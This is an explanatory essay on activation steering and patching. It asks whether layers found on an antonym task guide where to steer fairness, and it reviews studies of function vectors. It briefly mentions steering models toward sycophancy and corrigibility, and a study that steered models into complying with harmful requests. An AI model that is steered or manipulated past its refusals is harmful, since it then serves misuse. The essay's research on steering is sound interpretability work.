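# Does finding the heads and layers behind one task show where to steer a different behavior?

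## What does it mean to find a site on one task and steer another behavior there?

Activation steering changes a language model's output by altering the numbers the model computes as it runs, without retraining it or changing the prompt. Whoever uses it has to choose where in the model to intervene, from hundreds or thousands of candidate places. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, have methods for ranking those places by how much they matter. These methods are easiest to apply to simple tasks with one right answer, such as naming the opposite of a word.

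The behaviors people most want to change are rarely easy to score. Whether a model treats job applicants fairly, for example, shows up over whole paragraphs, and a human or a second model has to judge it. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* that such judging is expensive and subjective. One alternative is to run the search on an easier task and use the result to steer the harder behavior. Niranjan, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) did this in *On the Limitations of Steering in Language Model Alignment*, where they used antonyms to pick the layers at which to steer a model toward fairness. Here, the easier task is called the proxy task, the behavior one wants to change is the target behavior, and the place where one intervenes is the site.

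### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then converts the last token's final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It does no computing itself, but every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. At any depth, the stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. What one layer adds remains available to every later layer unless some layer removes it.

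Attention heads move information from one token position to another. On the prompt "hot → cold, wet →", a head at the final arrow can bring in information from the position of "cold" or "wet". Each layer has many heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs to the residual stream separately, so a researcher can change one head without changing the others in that layer.

After the heads comes the layer's MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small conventional neural network). It transforms the vector at each token on its own, with no input from other positions. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, put the whole layer into one line:

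stream after layer ℓ = stream after layer ℓ−1 + MLP output of layer ℓ + sum of the head outputs of layer ℓ

A head supplies one term of that sum. The stream after layer ℓ contains that term and everything else the model has computed at that position. This difference will matter when a researcher finds a head and then intervenes on a layer.

### Activation patching on an antonym prompt

Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. The antonym version needs two prompts, which here are based on a pattern from *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026).

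The clean prompt is "hot → cold, big → small, wet →". Its examples share a rule, so a competent model continues with "dry". During this run, the researcher saves the output of every attention head at the last token. Researchers commonly repeat this over many antonym prompts and average each head's outputs to get one mean output per head for the task.

The corrupted prompt is "house → cold, eagle → small, wet →". The layout, the answer words and the final word stay the same, but the examples no longer follow a rule, so the model gives "dry" a much lower probability.

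Then comes the patch. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt again, overwrites the output of a single head with its saved average from the clean prompts, and lets the rest of the model compute as usual. If "dry" becomes more probable, the head's clean output contained something that helps produce the antonym. The size of the change is the head's indirect effect:

indirect effect = P("dry" on the corrupted prompt, with the head's output replaced) − P("dry" on the corrupted prompt)

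If, for example, the model gives "dry" a probability of 0.10 on the corrupted prompt and 0.25 after the patch, the indirect effect is 0.15. The average indirect effect is the mean of this difference over many corrupted prompts, and over tasks where there are several. Computing it for every head gives a ranking of heads. In the models that Opiełka and colleagues tested, most heads scored close to zero and a handful scored clearly higher. The same method works for an MLP block or for the whole residual stream at one layer.

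Patching detects only the parts of a model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while copying them from an Italian version of the original prompt locates the parts that deal with the language. In the antonym case, both prompts end in "wet", so a head that represents the meaning of "wet" does much the same thing in both runs and scores near zero, even if the task depends on it. The prompts differ in whether their examples display a rule, so high-ranking heads may have more to do with picking up a rule from examples than with opposites as such.

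The direction of copying also affects which parts the test finds. The procedure above, called denoising, copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether a part is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether a part is necessary to keep the answer. If the model needs two heads working together to answer correctly, denoising misses both, because restoring one alone doesn't bring the answer back. If either head is enough, noising misses both, because the model can still answer using the head that wasn't corrupted.

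Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how far the two directions of copying disagree. They ranked all the attention heads of several models both ways and computed the correlation between the ranks, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. On a grammar task whose two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. On a task of completing "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name, it fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium when the corrupted prompts used different names altogether. Their explanation is that a head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing, and that this dependence grows as the two prompts become more different. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) had already reported that the choice of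 corruption and of output metric can change the result. A ranking of heads is specific to a task, a pair of prompt sets and a direction of copying, and calling the top head the model's "antonym head" leaves out most of that information.

### Steering vectors

Patching is mainly a diagnostic tool. To change a behavior in use, researchers more often add a steering vector. In its early form, described in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), the vector comes from one pair of opposed prompts such as "love" and "hate": run the model on each, and subtract the second activation from the first at a chosen layer. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with hundreds, which reduces noise. Each of their pairs consists of the same multiple-choice question followed by two different answer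 letters, one showing the behavior and one showing its opposite. In symbols, with h⁺ and h⁻ for the residual-stream activations of the two members of a pair at the chosen layer:

v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻) over all pairs

While the model writes its answer, the researcher changes the stream at that layer to

h + αv

where the coefficient α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes toward the opposite behavior.

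The steering gain is the effect of steering on the target behavior, and a site has high steerability if a large gain is possible there. One way to measure the gain is to take the average probability the model gives to the answer that shows the behavior when steered, and subtract the average without steering. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, Panickssery and colleagues added a vector for corrigibility (here, willingness to accept changes that people want to make to the model) at layer 13 with a coefficient of 1. The probability rose from 0.57 to 0.83, a gain of 0.26. Steering toward sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) at the same layer and coefficient slightly lowered the probability, from 0.63 to 0.60.

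Site and strength are separate choices, but they interact. The residual stream's typical size varies with depth, so the same α can be a small change at one layer and a large one at another. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the stream at that layer. Without such a correction, a difference between two sites may come from a difference in relative strength. Stronger steering also made free-form text worse for Panickssery and colleagues, who limited their coefficients for that reason.

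They chose their layer by trying every layer on the target behavior itself, rather than on a proxy task, and keeping the one with the largest effect. Anyone who can easily score the target behavior can do the same, and this is the natural alternative to searching on a different task.

### The inference, premise by premise

Finding a site on antonyms and steering fairness there involves an inference, which takes four premises.

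1. The site matters for the proxy task.
2. The same site matters for the target behavior.
3. A site that matters for a behavior is a good place to intervene on it.
4. A vector added at that site changes the target behavior and little else.

Patching on the proxy task tests only premise 1. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results apply to the distribution of prompts used and don't show how the model behaves outside it. A high indirect effect on antonym prompts is therefore evidence only about antonym prompts. Premise 2 needs separate evidence, either a second search on the target behavior or a reason to think that the two tasks use the same parts of the model.

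Premise 3 would be needed even if the proxy and the target were the same task. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, call it the unstated premise of much interpretability work, which finds where a model decides something and then intervenes there. Researchers often treat a successful intervention as proof that they found the right place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied changes to a model's weights rather than its activations. They pointed out that a successful intervention does not show that interventions work better where the localization is stronger. It also does not show that the site was necessary, since the same change might have been possible elsewhere, or that the site was the best choice.

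The same gap exists for steering, and is perhaps worse. A vector added at one layer enters the residual stream and reaches every later layer, including any that produce the target behavior. Steering at a layer picked for antonyms could well make a model's hiring stories fairer even if that layer has no special connection to fairness. The conclusion would then be true even though premise 2 was false. Only a comparison with other sites, at matched strength, can show whether the search on antonyms helped.

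Premise 4 concerns the damage steering does to other abilities. Raj tested seven behaviors in four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, and for each picked the strength that gave the largest gain while keeping the loss on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning within a limit. When Raj checked the chosen settings on new data, 37.5% of the nonzero settings still produced their gain and stayed within a limit of one percentage point. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did. Some of the settings that passed still damaged abilities that the three tests don't cover. A ranking by indirect effect doesn't show any of this, because the score measures only the effect on one answer in one task.

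### How the search and the intervention can differ

Five things can change between the search and the intervention: the behavior, the prompt format, the output measured, the operation performed, and the unit of the model it acts on. In the move from antonyms to fairness, the behavior changes by design. The other four tend to change too, often without being mentioned, and a change in any one of them could be enough to stop the search from showing where to steer.

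Changing the prompt format can change the vector even when the task stays the same. Opiełka and colleagues built vectors for the same concept from open-ended prompts and from multiple-choice prompts, each time using the heads with the highest indirect effects. The two vectors were nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions. If the vectors for antonyms differ this much between formats, a few-word antonym prompt is a doubtful guide to where to steer a story about a recruiter.

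Most localization work scores only one or a few output tokens, but no single token makes a paragraph biased. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues instead scored whole responses, measuring how much patching a head raises the probability of an entire answer in verse relative to one in prose. A score on a short answer may also not measure what the researcher supposes. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, made steering vectors from questions about social norms in which option A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. When A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", the vectors still pushed strongly toward the letters that had originally carried the target meanings (an effect of 3.00 on their log-likelihood scale) and slightly away from the meanings themselves (−0.33). On a different dataset,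 of moral judgments, the vectors followed meaning more than letters. Still, a higher score on lettered answers could come from steering toward the letter rather than its meaning. Gao and colleagues also found cases where multiple-choice scores and free-form answers led to different conclusions.

Researchers usually find a site by copying activations but steer by adding a vector to them. A copied activation is one that the model produced on a real prompt, or an average of such activations. Adding αv moves the current activation along v by any amount the researcher chooses, and can take it well outside the range the model normally produces. A head may therefore rank high because its exact clean output is useful, even though adding a vector of the same size in a direction drawn from other prompts does little. One remedy is to use the same operation for the search as for steering. *Probing and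 Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a search, which adds a steering direction at each layer in turn and measures the effect on the target behavior.

That search ended with a block of five neighboring layers because the effect was spread over several layers. Searching and steering can also work on different units, since searches often rank single heads while steering often acts on the whole residual stream at a layer. A layer can contain one head that matters a great deal for antonyms and dozens that do not, and a vector added after that layer acts on the sum of everything in the stream. The choice of unit can also change the side effects. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that steering a persona through the residual stream made the text less coherent, and that steering a small set of heads avoided much of the damage.

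Adding up the scores of individual heads also doesn't give their effect as a group. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues overwrote the 26 heads of a known circuit in GPT-2 small with activations from corrupted prompts, the model's preference for the right name dropped by about 4.7 in logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities). When they overwrote all 144 heads in the model, it dropped by only 3.68. If each head made a separate positive contribution, overwriting all of them would not have produced a smaller drop.

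### Four sites, with invented numbers

The figures in this example are made up. Suppose a researcher patches four candidate layers, A to D, on an antonym task and measures each layer's indirect effect. The researcher then adds a fairness vector at each layer in turn, at the same relative strength, and measures the steering gain, which is the rise in the probability of a fair answer. The table shows two ways this could turn out.

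| Layer | Indirect effect on antonyms | Gain in fairness, rankings agree | Gain in fairness, rankings disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

When the rankings agree, the antonym search helps choose where to steer. It identifies layer A, where the gain is 0.30, compared with the 0.155 that a random layer would give on average. When the rankings disagree, the search identifies the same layer, but the gain there is 0.06. A random layer would give about 0.16 on average, and the best layer, C, would give 0.31. The rank correlation between the two columns of scores is 1 in the first case and −0.8 in the second.

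A researcher who steers only at layer A sees an improvement in both cases, and could truthfully report in either that steering at the site found on antonyms made the model fairer. Telling the cases apart takes three more experiments, to measure the gains at layers B, C and D. Even results from all four layers deserve some caution, because two unrelated rankings of four items have a 1 in 24 chance of matching perfectly.

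Side effects can change the choice again. Suppose that in the second case steering at C lowers the model's score on a general knowledge test by 6 percentage points, and steering at D lowers it by 1. Someone who can accept a loss of up to 3 points should then choose D at this strength, even though the antonym search ranked it last. A weaker push at C might do better still, but again only measuring the target behavior can show whether it does.

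## What happened when an antonym task chose the layers for steering fairness?

Niranjan and colleagues studied where steering vectors fall short as a way of aligning language models with human values. Their May 2025 paper is a short proof of concept on one small model. They chose the layers as part of the set-up and did not study that choice. Still, this appears to be the only published study that used an antonym task to locate sites and then steered social values there. The direct evidence on the question is therefore three printed outputs, produced at three layers, with no other layers for comparison.

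### From opposite words to opposed values

They searched on antonyms mainly because an antonym task offers a two-way contrast with little ambiguity, which makes it easy to score. They don't argue at any length that the layers that matter for antonyms should also matter for fairness. But the values they steered come in opposed pairs, such as equality and inequality, so a layer that helps the model get from "hot" to "cold" might also handle the contrast between "impartial" and "prejudiced".

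One weakness of the analogy is that producing antonyms works in both directions. A part of the model that does this would turn "prejudiced" into "impartial" as readily as the reverse, so its importance for antonyms is no reason to expect it to favor either one. A hiring story also doesn't call for the opposite of anything. The model has to pick a candidate and give a reason, usually without naming a value. Niranjan and colleagues did not examine whether antonym heads carry anything relevant to that choice.

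To choose the layers, they had GPT-4 generate antonym pairs, then put them into prompts with several worked examples in question-and-answer form. The answers were correct antonyms in the clean prompts and unrelated words in the corrupted ones. They patched each head's clean activation into the corrupted run and recorded the change in the log probability of the correct answer. They selected layers 3, 8 and 18 from these hundreds of head scores, but did not give the rule they used.

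They then computed a direction for each pair of opposed values and added it to the residual stream, using a different layer for each pair. The last two columns of the table give each layer's relative depth in a 48-layer model and in a 28-layer model, because the paper is not entirely clear about which was used.

| Pair of values | Layer | Coefficient | Depth in 48 layers | Depth in 28 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
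| Non-partisan / partisan | 3 | ±8 | 6% | 11% |
| Equality / inequality | 8 | ±3 | 17% | 29% |
| Impartial / prejudiced | 18 | ±11 | 38% | 64% |

Niranjan and colleagues tuned the coefficients by hand and report that layers with more influence on the antonym task needed smaller coefficients. This is the study's closest link between the search and the steering. If the reported pattern holds, layer 8 should be the most influential of the three and layer 18 the least. But the three directions come from different words and may differ in length, and the typical size of the residual stream also varies with depth. Either difference could explain why one layer needed a coefficient of 3 and another needed 11. Since they steered each pair at only one layer, we can't separate the effect of the layer from the effect of the pair.

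### The three stories

Each printed example combines two of the values, and so two of the layers. In the first, a Christian recruiter chooses between Sean Morgan, a Christian man, and Maria Antonella Estupinan, an agnostic woman. Without steering, the model hired Morgan and remarked on the importance of the church. When steered toward equality and impartiality, it hired Estupinan "because she is the best candidate for the job". Niranjan and colleagues count this as a success because the stated reason changed from religion to merit.

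The second prompt describes the trial of a man named Farooq Hassan and stops just before saying what became evident about him. The unsteered model described a dangerous man with a history of violence, including an assault with a knife. When steered toward non-partisanship and equality, it wrote that Hassan was not a party to the lawsuit and knew nothing of it, and that the court found insufficient evidence to proceed. Niranjan and colleagues call this overcorrection. In their view, the steering removed an ethnic bias but also distorted the facts, because the evidence suggested that Hassan was involved.

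That reading is hard to accept because the prompt contains no evidence against Hassan. The knife attack appears only in the unsteered continuation, which was not part of the steered model's input. The steered text does have a fault, since a man on trial can hardly be unaware of the case. When steered toward "non-partisan", the model wrote that Hassan was "not a party", so the vector may have pushed it toward words related to "partisan" rather than toward even-handedness. Gao and colleagues similarly found that some vectors followed answer letters instead of meanings. Settling this would take more than one output, perhaps a few dozen.

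In the third story, students choose a president. One candidate, Kwame Matthews, is African American and an atheist, and the other, Lucy Fen Xiu, is East Asian and a Buddhist. The unsteered model wrote that Fen Xiu won and quoted from her acceptance speech, with no obvious bias. When steered toward non-partisanship and impartiality, the model announced the university's first female president and then described Matthews as "the first Asian-American woman" to hold the office. Niranjan and colleagues take the contradiction as a sign that steering struggles when a prompt contains several social details, and they suggest methods that adjust the steering to the context.

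They conclude that steering vectors are promising for value alignment but may not be a robust basis for alignment in general. But the failures could have other causes. Applying two vectors at once may have steered the model too strongly, the layers may have been badly chosen, or a small model from 2019 may have lost track of the story even without steering. The study doesn't separate these possibilities.

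### What the outputs can show

At most, the three stories show that adding these vectors can change what the model writes. Even that is uncertain, because language models usually pick each next word partly at random, and Niranjan and colleagues print one continuation per condition without giving their sampling settings. If the unsteered model would hire each candidate half the time and steering did nothing, a quarter of all pairs of runs would still have the unsteered run hiring Morgan and the steered run hiring Estupinan.

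They report no rates. Measuring one would require many continuations of each prompt, along with versions in which the details are swapped, so that Estupinan is the Christian and Morgan the agnostic. In the printed story, hiring Estupinan could mean that the model disregarded religion, but it could also mean that it favored the woman or the person named last. Each of the five characters has a different ethnicity and a different religion, so a change in how the model treats one of them can't be attributed specifically to ethnicity or religion.

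The study lists negative coefficients for all three pairs but prints no output steered toward inequality, prejudice or partisanship. If negative steering had reliably produced more discriminatory stories and positive steering fairer ones, that would be decent evidence that the directions carry the values, because a vector that merely disrupts the text would not have these opposite effects.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about whether the antonym task chose good layers for steering fairness. Niranjan and colleagues report steering only at layers 3, 8 and 18, without the comparisons a full test needs, such as random layers or layers found by a search on fairness prompts. Combining the layers also makes their separate effects harder to identify, because a vector added at layer 3 changes what reaches layers 8 and 18.

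The paper presents its result as a first demonstration, and these points don't count against it as one. They become a problem only if someone cites the hiring story as evidence that an antonym task shows where to steer fairness.

### What the head scores measured

Unlike in ordinary activation patching, Niranjan and colleagues scored each head while ablating (removing the contribution of) all the other heads in its layer, to isolate that head's own effect. But a head that works only together with another head in that layer will then score low, and a head whose work is normally duplicated by another may score high.

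The ablation also makes the choice of baseline important, and the paper doesn't specify which baseline it uses. For example, the correct antonym might have a log probability of −2.3 in the corrupted run, which falls to −2.9 when the other heads in the layer are ablated and rises to −2.7 when the remaining head's clean output is restored. The head's effect is then +0.2 compared with the ablated run, but −0.4 compared with the ordinary corrupted run, because ablating the other heads lowered the log probability by 0.6. With the second baseline, every head in a layer would share much of the same shift, up or down, so a whole layer could stand out for reasons that have little to do with any one head.

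The steering added a vector to the whole residual stream at a layer, rather than to the output of single heads. A high score for one head in layer 8 is more direct evidence for intervening on that head's output than for adding a vector to the residual stream there.

Layer 3 is a surprising choice. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-J and Qwen3-4B by their average indirect effect on negation tasks, and the high-scoring heads were in the middle to late layers. The results don't conflict, because negation is a different task and the method there did not ablate neighboring heads. Still, the scoring procedure could explain why such an early layer ranked among the top three for antonyms.

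### Which model was it?

Niranjan and colleagues name their model as GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and describe it as having 28 layers and 16 heads. But the original GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues), lists 48 layers for the version of that size. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) also lists 48 layers for GPT-2 XL, with 25 heads in each. The description by Niranjan and colleagues instead matches GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters, which has 28 layers with 16 heads each, according to its model card, *GPT-J 6B*.

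Niranjan and colleagues also mistakenly state that their choice of model matches that of Panickssery and colleagues, who used Llama 2 Chat. It was the earlier activation-engineering study with the "love" and "hate" prompts that steered GPT-2 XL.

We can only guess how the dimensions got mixed up. The error may have come from adapting a well-known exercise from ARENA, a training program in AI safety research. Students first extract antonym vectors from GPT-J and then work on steering vectors in GPT-2 XL, according to an unofficial course page, *Steering & function vectors*. Someone adapting that material could easily use a number from one half in the other, but the study contains no evidence that this happened.

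The consequences depend on where the error lies. If only the description is wrong, the layer numbers are still correct, and all three sites are in the first 40% of GPT-2 XL. If the search itself covered just 28 layers and 16 heads per layer of GPT-2 XL, it scored 448 of the model's 1,200 heads and skipped the last 20 layers. In the worst case, the search was run on GPT-J and the steering on GPT-2 XL, so the layer numbers would have no known relation to the steered model and the three stories would not test the step from antonyms to fairness. An error in the description is the most likely of these, because the parameter count and the caption of the score map both point to GPT-2 XL, but the text doesn't rule out the others.

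### Later work with more controls

No published study appears to have repeated the antonym test with the missing comparisons. Several studies from 2026 supply parts of what it lacked, but on other models and targets.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) steered 1,035 pairs of opposed features in three families of models. It tested both directions at each layer and at several strengths, scaled to the typical size of the residual stream at that layer. Steering worked across a broad region in the middle layers. If GPT-2 XL is similar, a search on antonyms could pick layers in that region and look successful even though many other layers would have worked about as well.

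However, the choice of where to steer can matter a great deal. *Selective Steering* (2026), a study of whether models can be pushed into complying with harmful requests, compares layers chosen by a criterion with random, early and late ones. The chosen layers gave success rates two to eight times as high, and on the smaller models the random and early choices almost completely failed. So a researcher can't assume that a random layer will do either well or badly.

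Even a study that searches for the layers behind the bias itself may not test whether steering works better there than elsewhere. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) studied TabPFN, a 12-layer transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. They measured how much its predictions changed when a person's recorded race changed, then removed each layer's contribution in turn. Layer 10 accounted for the largest share of the racial gap, but only 1.6%. Steering at layer 10 reduced the gap in seven of eight settings and increased it in the eighth. These effects were measured with confidence intervals, which makes them clearly better evidence than three stories. But Anderson and colleagues steered at no other layer, so we don't know whether layer 10 was a better place to steer than, for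 example, layer 4.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) provide the most complete layer comparison for fairness in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They gave language models pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or White Americans. Gemma-3-12B, their main model, approved about 27% of applications in each group. They took the average difference between the two groups' activations, added it at every second layer, and counted how many decisions flipped. Shifting the activations for approved applications with White names toward the Black average had little effect in the early and late layers. In layers 18 to 24 of 48, the strongest shift turned almost all of the 32 approvals into denials.

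The added vector was about the same fraction of the typical activation at layer 46 as at layer 24, so relative strength probably doesn't explain the weak effect in the late layers. As a placebo, Tripathy and Buckmann also built vectors from pairs of names within the same racial group, and these flipped far fewer decisions. The effect was mainly in one direction, as pushing denied applications with Black names toward the White average produced few approvals. A study that reports only positive pushes would miss that steering at a site can work well in one direction but barely work in the other.

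The sensitive layers came later in Qwen2.5-14B than in Gemma, and steering produced no reliable flips in Llama-3.1-8B. A layer number that works for fairness in one model is therefore a poor guide to where to steer another, even with the same task and method.

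## What do the attention heads found on word tasks carry?

Researchers have tested what attention heads found on word tasks carry by collecting the heads' outputs on those tasks and adding them to other prompts. Most of the results suggest that the heads carry a signal about which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate, mixed with information about the form of the answer. This is narrower than a general notion of opposites, which would have made a search on antonyms good preparation for steering fairness.

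### Building a function vector

Todd and colleagues first ran GPT-J on antonym prompts with worked examples and averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 12. When they added that average to prompts that contained a new word and no examples, the model gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. Something in the average evidently triggered the antonym task, and they wanted to separate it from everything else in the stream.

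Their procedure has four steps.

1. For each task, run the model on prompts with correct examples and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Score each head by its average indirect effect over all the tasks, with shuffled answers in the corrupted prompts.
3. Keep the heads with the highest scores. In GPT-J these are 10 of 448 heads, and in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 they are 100.
4. For each task, add up the average outputs of the heads that were kept.

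In symbols, with ā(h, t) for the average output of head h on task t, and A for the set of kept heads:

function vector for task t = sum of ā(h, t) over all heads h in A

The researcher adds the vector to the residual stream at a single layer, at the last token of a new prompt. Todd and colleagues mostly used a layer about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 in GPT-J).

The scores in step 2 are averages over many tasks, so every task uses the same heads. GPT-J's antonym vector and its English-to-French vector come from the same ten heads and differ only in what those heads output on the two sets of prompts. When Adler, Byers and Crovella searched GPT-J using antonyms alone (*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, 2026), they recovered seven of the ten, including the top five. The heads attend mainly to the answer words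 in a prompt's examples. These results fit better with heads that pick up whatever rule the examples follow than with heads specialized for opposites.

The positions of the heads are also a poor guide to where to add the vector, even when the search and the steering concern the same task. Six of GPT-J's ten heads are in layers after layer 9, so adding the vector at layer 9 supplies outputs that the model would normally compute only later. The search over heads determined what to add. A separate sweep over layers showed that adding it works in the early and middle layers, with a sharp drop in effect toward the end of the model.

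### What the vectors do in other prompts

Todd and colleagues tested only words that the model gets right when it has ten examples, so their percentages show how much of an existing ability the vector restores. Across six word tasks, adding the vector raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2. When they instead added the average of GPT-J's whole residual stream at the same layer, accuracy was only 9.5%. Adler and colleagues also tried sets of ten random heads in GPT-J, and accuracy was 1% at most. This is good evidence that finding the right heads helps with steering when the task stays the same.

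The antonym vector also worked inside ordinary sentences. After "When I think of x, I usually", with a test word in place of x, GPT-J never produced the antonym within five tokens without the vector, but did so 61.1% of the time with it. The vector can also override the prompt. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", it raised the rate of antonyms from 2.4% to 52.7%. Results were somewhat sensitive to layout. Across 20 prompt layouts, average accuracy on the six tasks without examples was 40.0%, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points.

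Decoding the antonym vector gives perhaps the best sign that it carries a general idea of opposition. Todd and colleagues passed each function vector directly through the part of the model that turns a final vector into word probabilities. For antonyms, the top five words were "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest reversal.

But those words, which make the antonym vector look like a concept of opposition, account for little of its effect. When Todd and colleagues built a new vector to match the original's top 100 words, it produced the right antonym only 4.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the original. A vector that matched the probabilities of all 50,000 or so tokens reached 39.6%.

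### Uneven results in other models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, repeated the procedure on up to 36 models from 14 families. They counted how often a function vector recovered at least 90% of the same model's accuracy with five examples. With settings close to the original ones, it did so in 20% of model-task combinations. Searching over the layer, number of heads and strength raised this to 52%. In 24% of combinations, even the best setting recovered less than half of the five-example accuracy. If anything, these figures overstate the method's success, because the search kept whichever setting scored highest.

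Da Silva and colleagues mapped the head scores for each task. In GPT-J, a few heads stand out on every task, as in the original study, but in Llama-3.1-8B the high-scoring heads vary from task to task. The comparison is qualitative, because they show the maps for these two models as representative examples and give no figure for the overlap. Even so, a claim about "the heads for word tasks" may be true of GPT-J and false of a newer model of about the same size.

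The number of heads that carry a task varies even more. For country capitals, two of GPT-J's heads were enough to get close to the best result. In Mistral-v0.3 7B, the vector for the same task did nothing useful until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Keeping only the ten top-ranked heads would miss nearly all the heads that matter for this task in Mistral. The best layer for adding the vector also varied widely across models and tasks, and in some models no layer worked.

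None of these studies tested GPT-2 XL, the model that Niranjan and colleagues say they steered toward fairness. The nearest evidence comes from GPT-2 small, which Adler and colleagues found could barely produce antonyms. For the capitals task, they injected a vector built from the heads' outputs, and the model named a capital city on all 120 test prompts, but almost always the wrong one. In a model that small, the vector seems to set the category of the answer without connecting it to the question. GPT-2 XL may well behave differently because it is more than ten times larger.

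### The same relation in another format

Opiełka and colleagues found their nearly orthogonal antonym vectors while comparing two ways of choosing heads. One was the usual patching score. The other measured whether a head represents a relation, such as "antonym" or "synonym", in the same way in every format. They used 1,050 prompts covering seven relations, each in open-ended English, in open-ended French or Spanish, and as English multiple-choice questions, and compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts. A head scored high if its outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, regardless of format. They call the sum of the top-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector.

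The two methods chose almost entirely different heads, though in similar layers. The two top-ten lists shared one head in Llama-3.1-8B and none in Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-72B. Even the top-100 lists shared only 6 to 39 heads. The difference matters for the step from antonyms to fairness, because anyone hoping for a general notion of opposites would want heads that represent the relation in the same way across formats. Patching, the method Niranjan and colleagues used, mostly misses those heads.

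One of their examples shows the difference in practice. They gave Llama-3.1-70B a prompt that mixes three examples of antonyms with two of English-to-French translation and ends with the word "salty". Without steering, the model leans toward translating, with a probability of 49% for "sa", the beginning of the French word for salty, and 2% for "sweet". They then added antonym vectors from each of the three formats. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, with the rise in percentage points.

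| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

All three function vectors came from antonym prompts. The one from English examples makes the model produce the opposite of "salty" in English. The one from French examples makes it produce "su" or "dou", the beginnings of French words for "sweet". The multiple-choice vector makes the model likely to print an opening bracket instead of an antonym. Every answer in the multiple-choice prompts is a letter in brackets, and the heads evidently carried that part of the format.

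The pattern extends beyond this single word in a single model. In the two larger models, function vectors from French prompts clearly raised the probability of French answers across relations. Vectors from Spanish prompts raised it almost as much, even though the prompts offered French as the only foreign language. The vectors seem to have carried a general signal to answer in a foreign language. In the two smaller models, the effect was negligible.

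Concept vectors are more consistent across formats, but they had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They worked on the "salty" prompt because it already contained antonym examples, so the vector only had to favor one task over another. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can strengthen one that is already present. A concept vector for antonyms would have little to strengthen in a story about a recruiter that contains no antonyms.

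The same heads can matter across prompt formats even though the function vectors are nearly orthogonal. An earlier study of Llama-3.1 by the same team, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), ranked heads first by patching English antonym prompts, and then by patching a mixture of English, French and multiple-choice prompts. The two lists of the top 100 heads overlapped by 89%, though some of that agreement was guaranteed because the mixture included the English prompts. But the 2026 study also patched activations from one format into another, and the same heads again ranked highest.

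So a change of format alters the vector much more than it alters the list of heads. This favors using the antonym search only to choose a site and getting the steering direction elsewhere, as Niranjan and colleagues did. However, every format in both studies used several worked examples of one relation, so we can't infer from the list's stability whether the same heads matter in a prompt with no examples and no single relation to find.

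### The same task in other words

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) reports much smoother transfer between wordings. The study tested 12 tasks in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with eight wordings of each task. For antonyms, the wordings include "The opposite of {X} is", "antonym({X}) =" and "What is the antonym of {X}?", where {X} is the test word. Nadaf built a vector from each wording and tried it on the other seven, which makes 56 pairs for each task in each model and 4,032 in total.

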